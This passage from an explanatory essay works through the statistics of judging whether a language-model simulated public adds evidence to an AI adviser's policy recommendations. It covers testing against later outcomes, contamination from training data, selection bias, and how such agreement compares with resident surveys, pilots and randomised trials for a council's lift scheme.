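The second source therefore needs information that the first lacks, or a method that fails in different circumstances. Separate prompts and job titles provide neither. In the simulations in *How Diversity Helps Jury Decisions*, by Grim, Singer and colleagues, a jury benefited when its subgroups had access to different evidence, because the jurors then had fewer facts in common. A survey gives the council a similar benefit, because residents know things about their own buildings that no model has had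 access to.

### Testing agreement against known outcomes

The council could measure what simulated approval is worth by trying its models on policies that other places have already tested:

1. Collect policies whose results first became public after both models had finished training.
2. Decide in advance what counts as success for each policy, such as a certain increase in the number of lifts within two years.
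3. Give the adviser only what officials knew beforehand, without web access, and record whether it recommends the policy.
4. Ask the simulated public separately, and record its first verdict without revising the policy.
5. Compare both verdicts with the outcome.

Among the policies that the adviser recommends, the likelihood ratio of simulated approval is

(share of successful policies approved) / (share of failed policies approved).

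The bottom share is how often the simulated public agrees when the adviser is wrong. It is the harder of the two to measure, because a decent adviser makes fewer wrong recommendations than right ones. With n errors, the 95% margin on a share s is 1.96√(s(1 − s)/n), which is widest when s is one half. A margin of ten percentage points then requires

n = 0.25 × (1.96/0.10)² ≈ 96 adviser errors.

If 30% of recommendations are wrong, the council needs 96/0.30, or 320, recommended policies. If the adviser recommends only half of the policies it sees, the council needs 640 in all. Testing a better adviser would take more policies.

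Suppose that the simulated public approves 168 of the 224 successful policies (75%) and 60 of the 96 failures (62.5%). The likelihood ratio is 1.2, with a 95% interval from about 1.0 to 1.4. Approval would raise confidence that a policy will succeed from 70% to 74%, but the true figure could be between 70% and 77%. With a test of this size, we could rule out approval being strong evidence, but we could barely distinguish weak evidence from none.

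Finding 320 policies would be difficult. Vivalt searched for economic studies with results first released in 2026 and had found 36 suitable papers by late November, of which only 21 were recent enough to test the newest model. At that pace, finding 320 would take about eight years. The 36 papers supplied 1,459 questions, but predictions about the same policy tend to be right or wrong together. If errors within a paper correlated at 0.1, those questions would provide only about as much information as 300 independent ones.

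Medicine has far more trials, but few are recent enough that a new model could not have seen their results in training. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) draws on 7,207 registered trials, but only five of the comparisons it set aside for testing came after Claude Haiku 4.5's training, and none came after Claude Sonnet 5's. The older Llama 3.1 70B had 217, from 152 trials. A council could also get a bigger sample by testing an older model, but it would learn less about the model it uses.

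### Leaks, selection and new kinds of policy

A model that has already seen a policy's outcome can repeat it instead of predicting it. If both models have seen it, they will tend to be right together, which makes the adviser look more accurate and agreement look more valuable. Vivalt therefore excluded papers whose findings had appeared earlier in any form, and asked the models to flag any results they recalled. The models flagged no results from the papers in the sample but recognised some of the excluded papers. Vivalt also repeated the analysis without the most accurately forecast papers, whose results the models were most likely to have seen.

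Another check is to change the policy and see whether the prediction changes. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* replaced the drug under study with an unrelated one. The predicted benefits shrank, as they should, although the results in placebo-controlled trials missed one of the two targets set in advance. The council could replace its lift scheme with an irrelevant one, such as repainting the stairwells. If the simulation still predicted easier access for older residents, the simulated public's approval of the lift scheme would have little to do with lifts.

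Leaks are easier to remove than selection bias. Governments mostly try policies that look promising, so the failures in the sample are ones that appealed to officials and might appeal to a simulated public too. The measured rate of agreement on failures could therefore overstate the rate for unusual recommendations that officials would have turned down. It could also understate that rate if officials had already rejected the policies that most easily fool language models. The test can't distinguish these cases because nobody knows how the untried policies would have turned out.

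A result may also fail to carry over from one kind of policy to another. The council should test for this by holding back whole subjects, for instance by estimating the likelihood ratio from health and transport policies and checking it on housing. Liu found that the way wrong answers clustered on one set of problems helped predict how a panel would do on another, but the prediction also needed accuracy and error correlation measured on the new problems. Liu estimates that a few hundred marked problems are enough, a number that is easy to reach in mathematics but hard to reach for policies.

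Even data about the policy being simulated may not help a simulator much. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) tests language models on two field experiments that raised COVID-19 vaccination in Ghana and Sweden. Some versions had extra training on related trials and surveys, some on a pilot of the experiment itself, and some on both. None reproduced how the interventions changed people's behaviour.

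### Another model or new data?

The likelihood ratio puts different kinds of evidence on one scale. Suppose the council is 70% confident in the lift scheme and can get one more piece of information. The figures below are illustrative.

| New information | Likelihood ratio if favourable | Confidence if favourable | Confidence if unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another adviser, ρ = 0.8 | 1.09 | 72% | 50% |
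| Another adviser, ρ = 0.4 | 1.41 | 77% | 50% |
| Simulated public | 1.27 | 75% | 65% |
| Survey of 100 residents | 1.38 | 76% | 63% |
| Pilot in 10 buildings | 6.9 | 94% | 31% |
| Randomised trial in 60 buildings | 16 | 97% | 33% |

The other adviser is also 70% accurate. The figures for the simulated public come from the previous section, which assumed that most residents approve of 60% of good policies and 40% of bad ones, and that the simulator's errors are independent of the adviser's. A random survey of 100 people would correctly identify the majority view about 90% of the time if approval across schemes averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 15 points.

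The survey is only slightly better evidence that the scheme works, since even approval in a perfect survey would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. But the survey doesn't inherit the adviser's mistakes. If the simulated public does, its ratio can fall to 1, while the survey's stays at 1.38. The council can also use real answers to learn who objects and to help correct a simulator's other predictions.

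The pilot and the trial do better because they measure whether lifts get built. Suppose a good scheme leads half of all buildings to install a lift within the period, and a bad scheme leads 20% to install one, the same as with no scheme. The pilot counts as favourable if at least four of its ten buildings install a lift, which happens 83% of the time with a good scheme and 12% with a bad one. The trial randomly assigns half of its 60 buildings to the scheme. At that size, it would detect a good scheme about 80% of the time and wrongly show a benefit from a bad one about 5% of the time.

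A poorly designed pilot study can lose most of this advantage. If people volunteer their buildings only when they are keen, perhaps 60% of those buildings would install a lift under a good scheme and 40% under a bad one. Four lifts in ten buildings would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, no better than approval in a perfect survey. Randomisation guards against this because these buildings are equally likely to end up in either group.

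The last column matters as much as the others. If the council would drop the scheme only when its confidence fell below 50%, neither the simulated public nor the survey could change its decision, and another adviser could at most leave it undecided. Only the pilot or the trial could lead it to drop a bad scheme.

Language models could still help the council decide what to test first. In one of Liu's experiments, two models answered every problem, and the full panel of four was used only when those two disagreed. This matched the full panel's accuracy on MATH-500 with an average of 2.2 answers per problem instead of four. A council with many schemes but money for only a few pilots could similarly start with the schemes on which its models disagree. It should also pilot a few randomly chosen schemes on which they agree, since any shared mistakes would be among those.
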